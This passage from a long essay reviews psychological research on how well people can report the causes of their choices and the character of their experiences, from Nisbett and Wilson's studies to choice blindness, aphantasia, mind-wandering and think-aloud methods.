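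In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

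Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie the ends together. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when Maier pressed them. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that other trials had shown to be useless. All of them said that the twirling weight, not the swinging cord, had helped them.

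People also report influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one. Other students watched the film out of focus. This also made no difference, and most of them correctly said so. This was the only one of their own studies in which Nisbett and Wilson found people reasonably accurate.

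They admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they picked badly. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did. They concluded that they had predicted the causes no better than the participants had reported them.

### The job applicant and the observers

To show where the explanations come from, Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows had women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers included or left out each of four details: that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also led some participants to expect to meet her. All the participants then rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how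 much each of the five factors had affected each rating.

Other people, the "observers", never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. The table gives the correlations.

| Rating | Participants' explanations with observers' predictions | Participants' explanations with the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
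| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The argument from these results runs roughly as follows:

1. The observers knew nothing about what had gone on in the participants' minds, so they must have relied on general beliefs about what affects such ratings.
2. The participants gave almost the same answers as the observers. They were right about intelligence, as the observers were, and wrong about the other three ratings in much the same way.
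3. The best explanation is that the participants relied on the same general beliefs.
4. So they did not use any special access to what had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness. Someone who correctly says what influenced her counts as aware of it only if she does better than an observer who has a general description of the situation.

The match on intelligence is much weaker evidence of a shared method than it looks, because participants and observers were both almost perfectly accurate about it, and two groups who are both right will agree however they got their answers. The other three ratings are better evidence, because people who make the same mistakes have probably made them in the same way.

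Even there, the participants might have had some access to their own thought processes that the study couldn't reveal. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that using the similarity between observers and participants as evidence confounds the test. They also think Nisbett and Wilson underestimated "demand characteristics", cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects. A participant who has to put a number on the effect of spilled coffee may give a sensible-sounding answer because the question seems to call for one. Her answer would then match the observers' even if she could have given a more accurate one.

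The researchers measured each effect by comparing the average ratings of people who had read different versions of the file, so they couldn't tell how the coffee had affected any particular woman's ratings. Similarly, in the detergent study, if the word pairs raise the frequency of an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the people who give it would have given it anyway. A student who says he answered "Tide" because his mother uses it therefore has roughly an even chance of being right.

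But the other half of those students did owe their answer partly to the words, and hardly any of them said so. Similarly, if every woman who read the file had been right about herself, the average of their explanations should have followed the average effects. So the averages are evidence that people made mistakes, but they don't show who did. How badly the participants did is less certain, because each correlation in the table is based on only five facts and could easily be far from the true one.

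### What the shoppers were asked

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think that many studies of this type underestimate what people know, because they ask about it badly. They set four conditions for a fair test:

- It should be *reliable*, so that the answers don't depend on irrelevant things such as wanting to look sensible.
- It should be *relevant*, which means asking only about information that the person used in deciding.
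- It should be *immediate*, before people have had time to forget.
- It should be *sensitive*, giving people the same reminders that they had when they decided.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails on relevance, a criticism that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller first made in 1978. The shoppers examined the stockings one pair at a time, usually from left to right. Suppose a shopper compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair if it was no worse. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would have led her to the last one. Position would have affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked, so she would be right to say that she chose on quality, not position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced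 the choice of flat.

They describe position as at most a *distal* cause, one that works through something closer to the decision. A man who orders spinach because he thinks it is healthy still knows why he ordered it, even if he has forgotten his mother telling him so when he was a child.

This is a good defence of the shopper's denial, but not of her whole explanation. If she followed the rule, the last pair won because the rule favours the later pair in a tie, and she left that out when she named the standard she was applying. We also don't know whether she followed the rule, because Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask about it.

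Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers did. If Newell and Shanks are right, the match in the job-applicant study is not typical.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

The most striking false explanations come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, known as P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. He then chose related pictures from a set. His right hand, controlled mainly by the left half, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel.

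The shovel presumably went with the snow. But when Gazzaniga asked about it, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that uses whatever information it has to make sense of what the person does.

The case shows that someone can explain his own action sincerely and fluently without any access to its cause and without noticing that he is guessing. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else. The speaking half of the patient's brain had no information about the snow because a surgeon had cut its connection to the other half. In most people that connection is intact, so the system that explains a choice may have access to its cause.

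Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found something similar in people who had not had surgery. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Most people didn't notice, and went on to explain why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

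The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tried their choice again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Politeness is unlikely to be the main reason people don't mention false feedback about their choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews after the experiment with faces had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were too polite to say so. In a thesis at Lund University, Gabriel Vogel also found that people still missed false feedback after he had told them to look for it.

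The explanations for switched choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real ones, but this doesn't show that people make up their reasons for real choices too. That inference has the same weakness as the argument from observers, because similar explanations can have different origins. Someone explaining a choice he never made has to make up a reason, since there is no true one to find, while someone explaining a real choice may be remembering. Carruthers also relies on confabulation to defend his theory of self-interpretation, as Peters (2017) explains.

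Choice blindness is also partly a failure to remember a face or a taste. Someone who has forgotten which of two strangers he picked will accept the wrong photograph, even if he knew his reasons well when he chose.

### The guided interview

Claire Petitmengin thought people might do better with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), she, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some of the choices an expert interviewer guided people through describing how they had chosen. They reported that people missed the switch 79.6 per cent of the time in the original procedure and 20 per cent of the time with the interview.

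Given this large difference, Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but think they can become aware of it through particular mental acts, which an interviewer can teach them.

The result has a simpler explanation, however. Someone who spends a long time describing how he chose a face will probably remember the face better, and so be more likely to notice when he is given the wrong one. Being asked so many questions about one choice may also make him suspicious. He can notice the switch without knowing what caused his choice. For example, he might be sure that he picked the other woman but wrong that he picked her for her smile.

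A better comparison would give other people an equally long interview about what the two faces looked like, without asking how they had decided. If they noticed just as many switches, the benefit would come from memory. Researchers would need separate evidence of what had influenced each person to test their descriptions of how they decided, and detecting a switch doesn't provide it.

### Choosing a home to rent

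Researchers can get such evidence by having one person make many choices. If a woman picks one home from each of a hundred pairs, and the homes vary in size, traffic and kitchen quality, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate how much weight she gives each feature, then compare these weights with the ones she says she used. This avoids the problem of group averages because it gives a separate result for each person.

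The early results were discouraging. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers choosing stocks, the correlation between the weights they stated and those estimated from their choices was only 0.34. Newell and Shanks think the method partly explains this low correlation. The stated weights came from a single set of ratings made after all the choices, whereas the estimated weights drew on every choice. People may also confuse how important something is in general with how much they relied on it.

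People seem to know more when they only have to recognise their weights. In a study that Newell and Shanks describe, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of the weights that different doctors had used, and picked the three that looked most like his or her own. The right chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They probably didn't remember the chart itself, since the weights came from a statistical analysis of their decisions, not from anything they had said.

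Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran the most thorough test so far. In each of three studies, they recruited 300 Americans online, who made 100 choices between two options described by nine features. Two of the studies were about homes to rent and the third was about films. Afterwards people rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

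- deciding on a single feature and ignoring the rest
- counting every feature they cared about equally
- noting only which option was better on each feature, and not by how much

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Morris and colleagues found that only about 40 per cent of people did this, so the earlier studies had probably compared many people's reports with the wrong model.

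For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the stated and estimated weights, which averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Excluding people who relied on a single feature, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported all three, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

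Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They matched each of 421 observers with someone from the first study of homes or the study of films, and showed the observer all of that person's choices. Only the observers earned more money for identifying the weights more accurately, but the people who had made the choices still had a higher average correlation, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

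This is a harder test than the one in the job-applicant study, where observers had only a one-line description. It's good evidence that people know something about their own choices that they don't get from watching themselves choose. The result also surprised decision scientists. Of the 147 who were given a description of the studies of homes, only three predicted a correlation of 0.80, and the average prediction was 0.44.

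People might get this knowledge by inference rather than direct access. A woman who knows that she has always hated small flats, for example, may conclude that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues think such inferences can't fully explain the knowledge, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and so on. But neither finding rules out that inference explains all of it.

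The task also made awareness fairly easy. A table on the screen listed the features by name, and the researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Someone who decides "I'll go for the biggest one" and does so a hundred times only has to remember her plan. She does know why she chose as she did, but this tells us little about whether people are aware of influences the table didn't list, such as whether a home appeared on the left or the right. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by using subtle visual cues to change how people choose and seeing whether they can report the change.

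### Predicting one's own bias

Implicit attitudes, which are quick, automatic likes and dislikes, are a likely place to find influences that people can't report. Psychologists try to measure these attitudes by timing people's responses. In the Implicit Association Test, a person uses two keys to sort faces and words. If she is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, psychologists score her as having an implicit preference for white people. These scores often differ from the attitudes people report, and many psychologists took this as a sign that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes.

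In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on five of these tests, each about different social groups, before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly good, with an average correlation of more than 0.5 between a person's five predictions and her five scores. They were also more accurate than they would have been if people had relied only on beliefs about how others respond.

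People might still work out their scores from facts anyone could know about them, such as their race or age. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi tested this possibility in 2023, using much larger samples and a far wider range of topics, and found that such facts did not fully explain the accuracy of people's predictions.

So the gap between the scores and what people say doesn't show that they are unaware of their implicit attitudes. A man may notice a brief unease when he sees a certain kind of face, and think it unjustified. If someone asks his opinion of the group, he sincerely says that he has nothing against them, but he can use the unease to predict his score. He knows about a present feeling, but he may have no idea where it came from or whether it affected a hiring decision he made last week.

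### Whether introspection is what failed

Nisbett and Wilson thought that a person knows what she is attending to and what her current sensations are, and knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. But they thought she lacks access to the process that produced them. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once, but you can't say how you retrieved it.

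*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection targets. A shopper might introspect her process of deciding as she compares pairs of stockings, but she can only reason afterwards about what caused that process. On this view, the stocking study tests her reasoning and memory, and gives no grounds for distrusting her introspection.

Introspection probably couldn't have revealed the effect of position, because saying that position influenced a shopper means that she might have chosen differently if the stockings had been in a different order. She couldn't have learned that from anything in her mind at the time, however clearly she was aware of it. The researchers found the effect only by counting the choices of dozens of people.

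But this defence goes too far if it means that people never know why they do things. A woman who takes an umbrella because she has heard the forecast seems to know her reason without doing an experiment. She thought about the rain, decided on that basis, and can report both. The people choosing homes were often in the same position. If the woman also claims that she would have left the umbrella behind had she not heard the forecast, she could be wrong. A psychology professor in Maier's experiment said that he had solved the problem by picturing monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have pictured them, but that doesn't show that the picture gave him the solution.

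People can therefore report a cause most reliably when they consciously took it into account. Sackur adds that they can report some of the smaller steps in a task, such as where their attention went as they searched a display. But they have to reconstruct the influence of things they didn't treat as reasons, including the order of the options, a word they learned earlier or the presence of other people. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overheard what sounded like a seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them was to help. The witnesses persistently denied that the others had affected them. A witness might correctly remember thinking that it didn't sound serious, without knowing that he thought so because nobody else had moved.

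Most of these errors are not about a current or very recent mental state, so they are not failures of introspection. The position of a pair of stockings isn't a mental state, and someone who accepts the wrong photograph has misremembered a face. An experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray is a better candidate. People who were afraid of snakes listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm whenever a picture of a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not heartbeats, but they didn't report being any less frightened of snakes. Perhaps their fear had faded without their noticing, which would be a failure to detect a present emotion. Or they may have been just as frightened but more willing to approach the snake, in which case their report was true.

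## Reports of what an experience is like

Valins and Ray's only direct way of telling whether their participants' fear of snakes had faded was to ask them. In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte gave a reason to doubt that asking could ever work. To describe his own reasoning, a man would have to reason and watch himself reasoning at once, and "the thinker cannot divide himself into two". An astronomer can observe a star because his eye is separate from it, but a man observing his own reasoning would have to use the same organ to reason and to observe.

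The strict version of the argument assumes too much, since one part of a brain could monitor another, as Armstrong later proposed. Psychologists worried more about a weaker version, that paying attention to a mental process disturbs or stops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways they answered it.

The American psychologist William James conceded that describing an experience while having it can spoil it, and recommended looking back instead. For example, a woman who has just lost her temper can describe her anger a moment later. She has to do this before she forgets, and she must somehow avoid watching herself while she is angry. Beeper sampling avoids this second problem by prompting people for reports when they don't expect it.

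The philosopher Franz Brentano distinguished observing a mental process from merely perceiving it. Observation takes full attention, and a person who tries to observe his own rage will find it cooling. But someone listening to a violin is also incidentally aware of hearing it, and this "inner perception" doesn't disturb the hearing. Brentano thought that all other psychological knowledge depends on inner perception. As *Brentano's Project of Descriptive Psychology* explains, when we say that another person is angry, we attribute to her a feeling like the anger we have felt ourselves. Brentano admitted that inner perception lacks the advantages of careful observation, so he supplemented it with memory.

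Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a psychology laboratory in Leipzig, thought memory was seriously flawed as a way to study experience, because people can't discover anything in a remembered experience that they didn't notice at the time, and they may mix in details from other experiences. He wanted trained people to attend to their experiences as they happened, but only to simple ones that attention hardly changes. He claimed, for example, that seeing red is much the same whether or not one is introspecting. He reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. He thought psychologists should study the more complex parts of the mind through language, myth and custom.

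Wundt's restriction to simple experiences held up fairly well. Early psychologists agreed on how faint a light or sound could be before people stopped noticing it, and on how colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness. They disagreed about the structure of emotion, the effects of attention, imageless thought and even how many basic elements experience has. Kriegel reports totals of over 40,000 elements from Titchener's laboratory and 11,000 from Oswald Külpe's. Both laboratories used highly trained observers, so training alone did not produce agreement.

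### Schwitzgebel's doubts

Most philosophers who deny that introspection is infallible still expect it to get the broad outlines of a present experience right. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people often get these outlines wrong, even when they are calm, sincere and taking their time. His claim is about reports of what current experience is like, not reports of what caused a choice.

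Emotion is his first example. He asks whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the chest, and whether it is anything more than bodily feelings. Most people find these questions hard, though they have felt joy many times and can easily answer equally basic questions about cars, such as how many wheels they have. He describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none. He says she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

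His second example is the clarity of vision. The eye picks up fine detail only in a central area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, yet many people looking at a desk will say they see a fairly wide stretch of it sharply at any one moment. Daniel Dennett suggested demonstrating this limit with a playing card. A person stares straight ahead, holds the card at arm's length off to one side, and moves it slowly inwards. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre it has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

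The card measures what people can see, not what the experience is like, and Schwitzgebel allows that background knowledge might make the experience sharper than what the eyes deliver. So he asks people to keep one part of a book cover in mind while their eyes move around the rest of it. Most of those he has talked to end up saying, to their surprise, that only a tiny, shifting area is clear. He suspects that they were wrong at first because people normally look straight at whatever part of the scene they ask themselves about, so it always looks clear, just as a fridge light is always on when someone opens the door to check.

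Finally, he describes a 2002 summer seminar at which professional philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thinking has a feel of its own. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight said that it doesn't, a split nobody would expect over whether there was a table in the room.

One objection is that nobody can prove any of these people wrong, because there is no independent record of what they experienced, just as there was none for the dentist's patients. When Schwitzgebel's wife sees anger in his face, he may be angry without feeling it, so his report of what he felt would be correct.

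He replies that he doesn't need to know who is wrong. The people who changed their minds about the desk were mistaken either before or after the change, and they used introspection both times. If the philosophers at the seminar have similar minds, at least eight of them misjudged something that had been going on in them all week.

There are two ways to resist this. One is to say people's experiences do differ as much as their reports. Schwitzgebel finds that hard to believe, because people's feet and livers vary only within limits, and he sees no differences in eyesight or reasoning to match the disagreements. The other is to say introspecting changes the experience, so that a person sees a broad area clearly when she expects to and a small one when she doesn't. Her reports would then be true, but they would tell us little about experience that nobody is examining. She would also be wrong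 to think her first report was mistaken.

A more technical objection is that a report of how things *seem* cannot be false, since if it seems to someone that things seem a certain way, then they do seem that way. Schwitzgebel points out that "seems" has two meanings here. "It seems that the government will lose" expresses an opinion and doesn't describe an experience. "The upright line seems longer" describes how a drawing looks, and can be true even for someone who knows that the lines are equal. A person can have a false opinion about how a drawing looks to her. For example, she might be told that a cross produces an illusion of length and persuade herself that she sees it when she doesn't.

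He accepts that it is hard to be badly wrong about severe pain or about the colour of a bright red object straight ahead. He also accepts that a few judgments, such as "I am thinking", are true simply because someone makes them, but he says this does not depend on skill at introspection. Like Morales, he thinks that philosophers have relied too much on such examples. Giustina and Kriegel answer that his cases show only that people misclassify their experiences. Even so, misclassification is enough to make the reports unreliable.

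Schwitzgebel's examples are difficult questions, and most are about what a whole kind of experience is like or how it is structured. Hardly any concern what a person felt at one moment. To find out whether this matters, researchers need evidence of the experience other than the person's report, which they have found for a few kinds of experience.

### Colour at the edge of vision

Most people would say that their whole field of view is in colour. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested how much of that colour people would notice losing. They had 160 people look around filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal, in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The first four scenes were normal. Seven seconds into the fifth, everything outside the area where the person was looking began to lose its colour. It was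 entirely grey five seconds later and stayed grey for the last eight seconds, while the patch of colour followed the person's gaze.

The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions, from whether anything had been strange to whether the colours had been different. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no to everything and confirmed it after seeing the effect again. There were 40 people for each size of patch:

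| Radius of the coloured area | People who noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The smallest patch covers less than 5 per cent of the normal visual field. Everyone could easily see the grey edges once the researchers pointed them out, so a lack of colour receptors at the edge of the eye does not explain why people missed them. According to *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, people often exaggerate how poor peripheral colour vision is. In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the trick watched for the change, but on average they still missed it about half the time when it began 37.5° from the centre.

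Cohen and colleagues conclude that the impression of a richly coloured world is largely wrong. Their results show that people overestimate how much missing colour they would notice, but it is harder to say what the 12 people who noticed nothing with the smallest patch were experiencing. They may not have experienced colour at the edges even before it was removed, in which case the ordinary impression is an error about experience. Their experience may instead have turned grey without their noticing. Or their brains may have kept filling in the colours they expected, so that their experience stayed colourful, as they believed, and they were wrong only about the film.

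They might also have noticed the change and forgotten it. The researchers admit that their method cannot rule this out, but they doubt that anyone would forget so striking a change within seconds.

Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory supplies the missing colour in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality, and later turned their heads towards a view that had lost its colour except in the middle. Two of the six who had just seen the neighbouring part of the scene noticed the loss, and none of the six who had just seen a plain grey image did. With only one critical trial per person, this is far too little data to settle the question.

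In 2016 the philosopher Rik Peels raised the more basic objection that experiments on unnoticed changes either do not concern introspection or fail to show that it is unreliable. The people in the headsets were looking at an orchestra, not examining their experience, and were then asked about the film. The objection seems right about the 30 per cent. But people are confident beforehand that they see colour everywhere, which is a belief about their experience, and the experiment does give them a reason to doubt it.

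### Vivid images and no images

In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe how bright and sharp the picture was. Some described it as almost like seeing the table. Others, including several scientists, told him that "mental imagery" was only a figure of speech. Psychologists have used questionnaires like his ever since, without knowing whether people who answer differently have different images or describe similar images differently. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues coined the term *aphantasia* for the condition of people who report no visual imagery.

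Joel Pearson and colleagues found a way to test these reports using binocular rivalry. If one eye sees a green pattern and the other a red one, a person sees the two patterns alternate every few seconds rather than a mixture. Pearson's group asked people to imagine one of the patterns for several seconds, then briefly showed them both patterns. People tended to see the one they had just imagined, as though they had already been shown it faintly. To catch anyone who merely reported the imagined colour, the researchers mixed in displays that were actually half red and half green.

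In a study published in 2011, people also rated the vividness of each image before the two patterns appeared. The more vivid they said an image was, the more likely they were to see the matching pattern. Because the rating came first, they could not have based it on which pattern they saw. So on this task people can tell, from one moment to the next, roughly how strong their images are.

Rebecca Keogh and Pearson gave the test to 15 people with aphantasia in 2018. Imagining a pattern had no reliable effect on which one they saw, whereas it had a clear effect on average in a much larger comparison group. A 2022 study of pupil size, led by Lachlan Kay, makes it less likely that this is because people who believe they have no imagery don't try to imagine anything. The pupils of 42 ordinary participants were narrower when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones, and the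 difference was larger when they rated the image as more vivid. The pupils of 18 people with aphantasia showed no sign of this, though they narrowed normally at real bright triangles. Their pupils also widened more when they were asked to imagine four triangles rather than one. Pupils widen with mental effort, so these people were apparently trying.

These results weaken one of Schwitzgebel's arguments. He doubted that experience could differ radically between people with similar bodies and behaviour, but said the case would be different if their physiology varied with their reports. Physiology does vary with reports of imagery, so if one person says they can picture a breakfast table and another says they can't, both may be right.

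The tests compare groups, and both effects are small enough that a single person's result means little, so the tests don't show that every such report is correct. In 2025 a team that included Pearson scanned people with aphantasia while they tried to imagine patterns. The team could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which pattern each person was attempting. This activity differed from the activity during real seeing in a way that other people's did not. Perhaps the brain can represent a pattern without producing any experience of one, as the participants' reports imply. Someone who distrusted the reports could say that the participants had a faint image and failed to notice it.

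### Seeing or only imagining

People can mistake something they see for something they imagine, though even those with vivid imagery rarely make the opposite mistake. In 1910 Cheves Perky, working in Titchener's laboratory, asked people to imagine a banana on a screen while she secretly projected a faint picture of one. They described the projected banana as something they had imagined, and some were surprised that it was standing on end.

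Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming returned to the problem in 2023. They asked several hundred people to imagine tilted stripes while watching flickering visual noise, and on the last trial real stripes sometimes faded in. Only that trial mattered for each person, because people start looking for real pictures once they know that some may appear. People were more likely to say that they had seen something real if it matched what they were imagining. This is the opposite of Perky's result, and it suggests that the brain adds the imagined and real signals together, and that people judge the total to be real if it passes a threshold. Ordinary mental images are usually too weak to pass it.

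In a 2025 study, Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people as they looked for a faint pattern that was present half the time. The participants also imagined either that pattern or a different one, and said how vivid the image was. When they vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they more often reported seeing it, even when it was absent. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps recognise objects, predicted whether they would call the pattern real, regardless of whether it was. The anterior insula, a region further forward, seemed to turn this graded signal into a yes-or-no judgement.

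A scan of 26 people can't show that these regions cause the judgment. But together the two studies suggest that people use the strength of an experience to infer whether they are seeing or imagining something, rather than detecting the difference directly by introspection. The inference works well in daily life but goes wrong when a real pattern is very faint or an imagined one is unusually strong. Someone may therefore be right that she is experiencing vivid stripes but wrong that she is seeing them.

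### Delays and daydreams

People can also be wrong about how long their own thinking took. In 2008, Guido Corallo, Jérôme Sackur and colleagues asked participants, after each trial of a simple task, to mark on a scale how long they had taken to respond. When the task was only to say whether a number was larger or smaller than 45, the estimates followed the true times closely. People even noticed the small extra time they needed for numbers near 45.

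The researchers then added a second task, judging a tone that came at varying intervals before the number. When the number follows the tone very closely, people answer it a few tenths of a second late, because the brain has to finish deciding about the tone before it can start deciding about the number. This delay is one of the most dependable findings in psychology, but it was missing from people's estimates. They reported taking about as long over the number as when the two were further apart.

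Corallo and colleagues concluded that people can time a decision only while the central process that makes it is free. While that process is busy with the tone, the decision about the number is delayed, and people are unaware of the delay. Donna Bryce and Daniel Bratzke proposed in 2014 that people base their estimates on how difficult the trial felt, without timing themselves at all. The delay doesn't make the number harder to judge, so it wouldn't affect the estimate. On either account, someone can give good estimates for hundreds of trials and then miss a large delay without sensing that her estimates have got worse.

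People can also daydream while reading without noticing. In 2004 Jonathan Schooler and colleagues asked students to read *War and Peace* for 45 minutes and press a key whenever they caught their minds wandering. The students caught themselves a little over five times on average. The researchers also interrupted some of them at unpredictable moments to ask whether they were paying attention. About 13 per cent of the time, their minds had wandered and they had not yet noticed.

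In a later study, 54 men drank either alcohol or a placebo before reading. The drinkers were about twice as likely to be daydreaming when interrupted, but they caught themselves no more often. Alcohol seems to have made their minds wander more and made them worse at noticing it.

These studies rely on people's reports that their minds had wandered, and eye movements offer some support for those reports. When four volunteers read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* while a camera recorded their eyes, they looked at each word for longer just before they reported daydreaming, and the time they spent on it depended less on whether it was long or rare. So people's answers to a direct question were fairly trustworthy, but they could daydream for several minutes without noticing, because nothing had led them to ask themselves what they were thinking about.

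### Thinking aloud

In the 1980s the psychologist Anders Ericsson and the artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon set out conditions under which they thought reports of thinking could serve as scientific data. A person solving a puzzle should say whatever passes through her mind as she works, without explaining or justifying it. If she is multiplying 24 by 36, she might mutter "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two". She is only saying aloud what she was already attending to. If the researcher asks why she began with the six, she has to work out an answer, and may start thinking about the problem differently.

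Ericsson and Simon could check such reports against behaviour. People who say they are using a certain method should look at the parts of the puzzle it needs, in the right order, and take as long as it requires. On many tasks, the reports fitted people's eye movements and response times.

They also cited a 1978 experiment by Hamilton and Sanford. People saw two letters, such as MO or RP, said whether they were in alphabetical order, and then described how they had decided. On some trials they said the answer had come automatically. They had answered these quickly, and the distance between the letters had not affected their speed. On other trials they said they had run through part of the alphabet, such as "L, M, N, O", and the more letters they reported, the longer they had taken.

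The simplest explanation for a participant getting the number of letters right is that she remembered reciting them. She might have noticed that she was slow and concluded that she must have recited some letters, but it would be hard to work out how many from differences of a fraction of a second.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons between people who reported their thoughts during a task and people who did the same task in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants in all. Simply thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did (r = −0.03, where 0 is no relation), although Comte would have expected the talking to disrupt the thinking. When researchers asked for descriptions or explanations, people did better than in silence, presumably because explaining a problem helps to solve it. So for tasks of this kind, the weaker version of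 Comte's objection is true only if people have to comment on what they are thinking.

Thinking aloud doesn't affect performance, but this doesn't prove that the reports are accurate, let alone complete. The method works best for thoughts that are already in words, one after another, and speakers leave out whatever they weren't attending to. It also takes some maturity. John Flavell and colleagues found in 1995 that five-year-olds who had just been asked to think about which room they kept their toothbrush in often denied having thought about anything.

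### Grounds for limited trust

Kriegel (2013), in *A hesitant defense of introspection*, thinks that Schwitzgebel has refuted only an exaggerated view of introspection. It doesn't have to be infallible, or to catch everything, to be useful as evidence. Kriegel sets two minimal conditions:

- A person who introspects a certain experience is more likely to be having it than if she did not introspect it.
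- A person who has the experience is more likely to introspect it than if she did not have it.

Kriegel compares introspection with the sense of smell. A person may smell raspberries that aren't there, or fail to smell some that are, but raspberries are more likely to be nearby when she smells them than when she smells nothing. Creatures whose only sense was a human sense of smell would be less sure of their surroundings than people are, both because smell is weak and because they could not check it by looking or touching. Kriegel thinks people are in this position when it comes to their own minds.

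He makes exceptions for experiences that disappear under attention, and Comte was right about these. A basketball player absorbed in a game cannot examine the absorption without interrupting it, and a sensation at the margin of awareness stops being marginal when someone attends to it.

The aphantasia and alphabet studies suggest that the conditions hold for images and for sequences of conscious thoughts. But the conditions are very weak, and they are really a single condition, because if one thing makes another more likely, the second also makes the first more likely. A person who reported a visual image at 12 per cent of the moments when she had one, and at 11 per cent of the moments when she didn't, would meet it, but we could learn little from her reports. Kriegel wants only to show that introspection counts as evidence, and he does. How strong that evidence is depends on the size of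 the difference between the two percentages, which varies from one kind of report to another.

Kriegel also points out that psychologists rely on introspection more than they admit. Roger Shepard's 1971 experiment showed that people take longer to match two drawings of a shape the more one is turned relative to the other, as if they were rotating an image in their heads. Kriegel thinks that the idea came from introspection and that the reaction times only confirmed it. People had likewise reported seeing numbers in colour since the nineteenth century, and Vilayanur Ramachandran confirmed their reports much later, when he found that such people could pick out certain digits on a crowded page faster than other people could.

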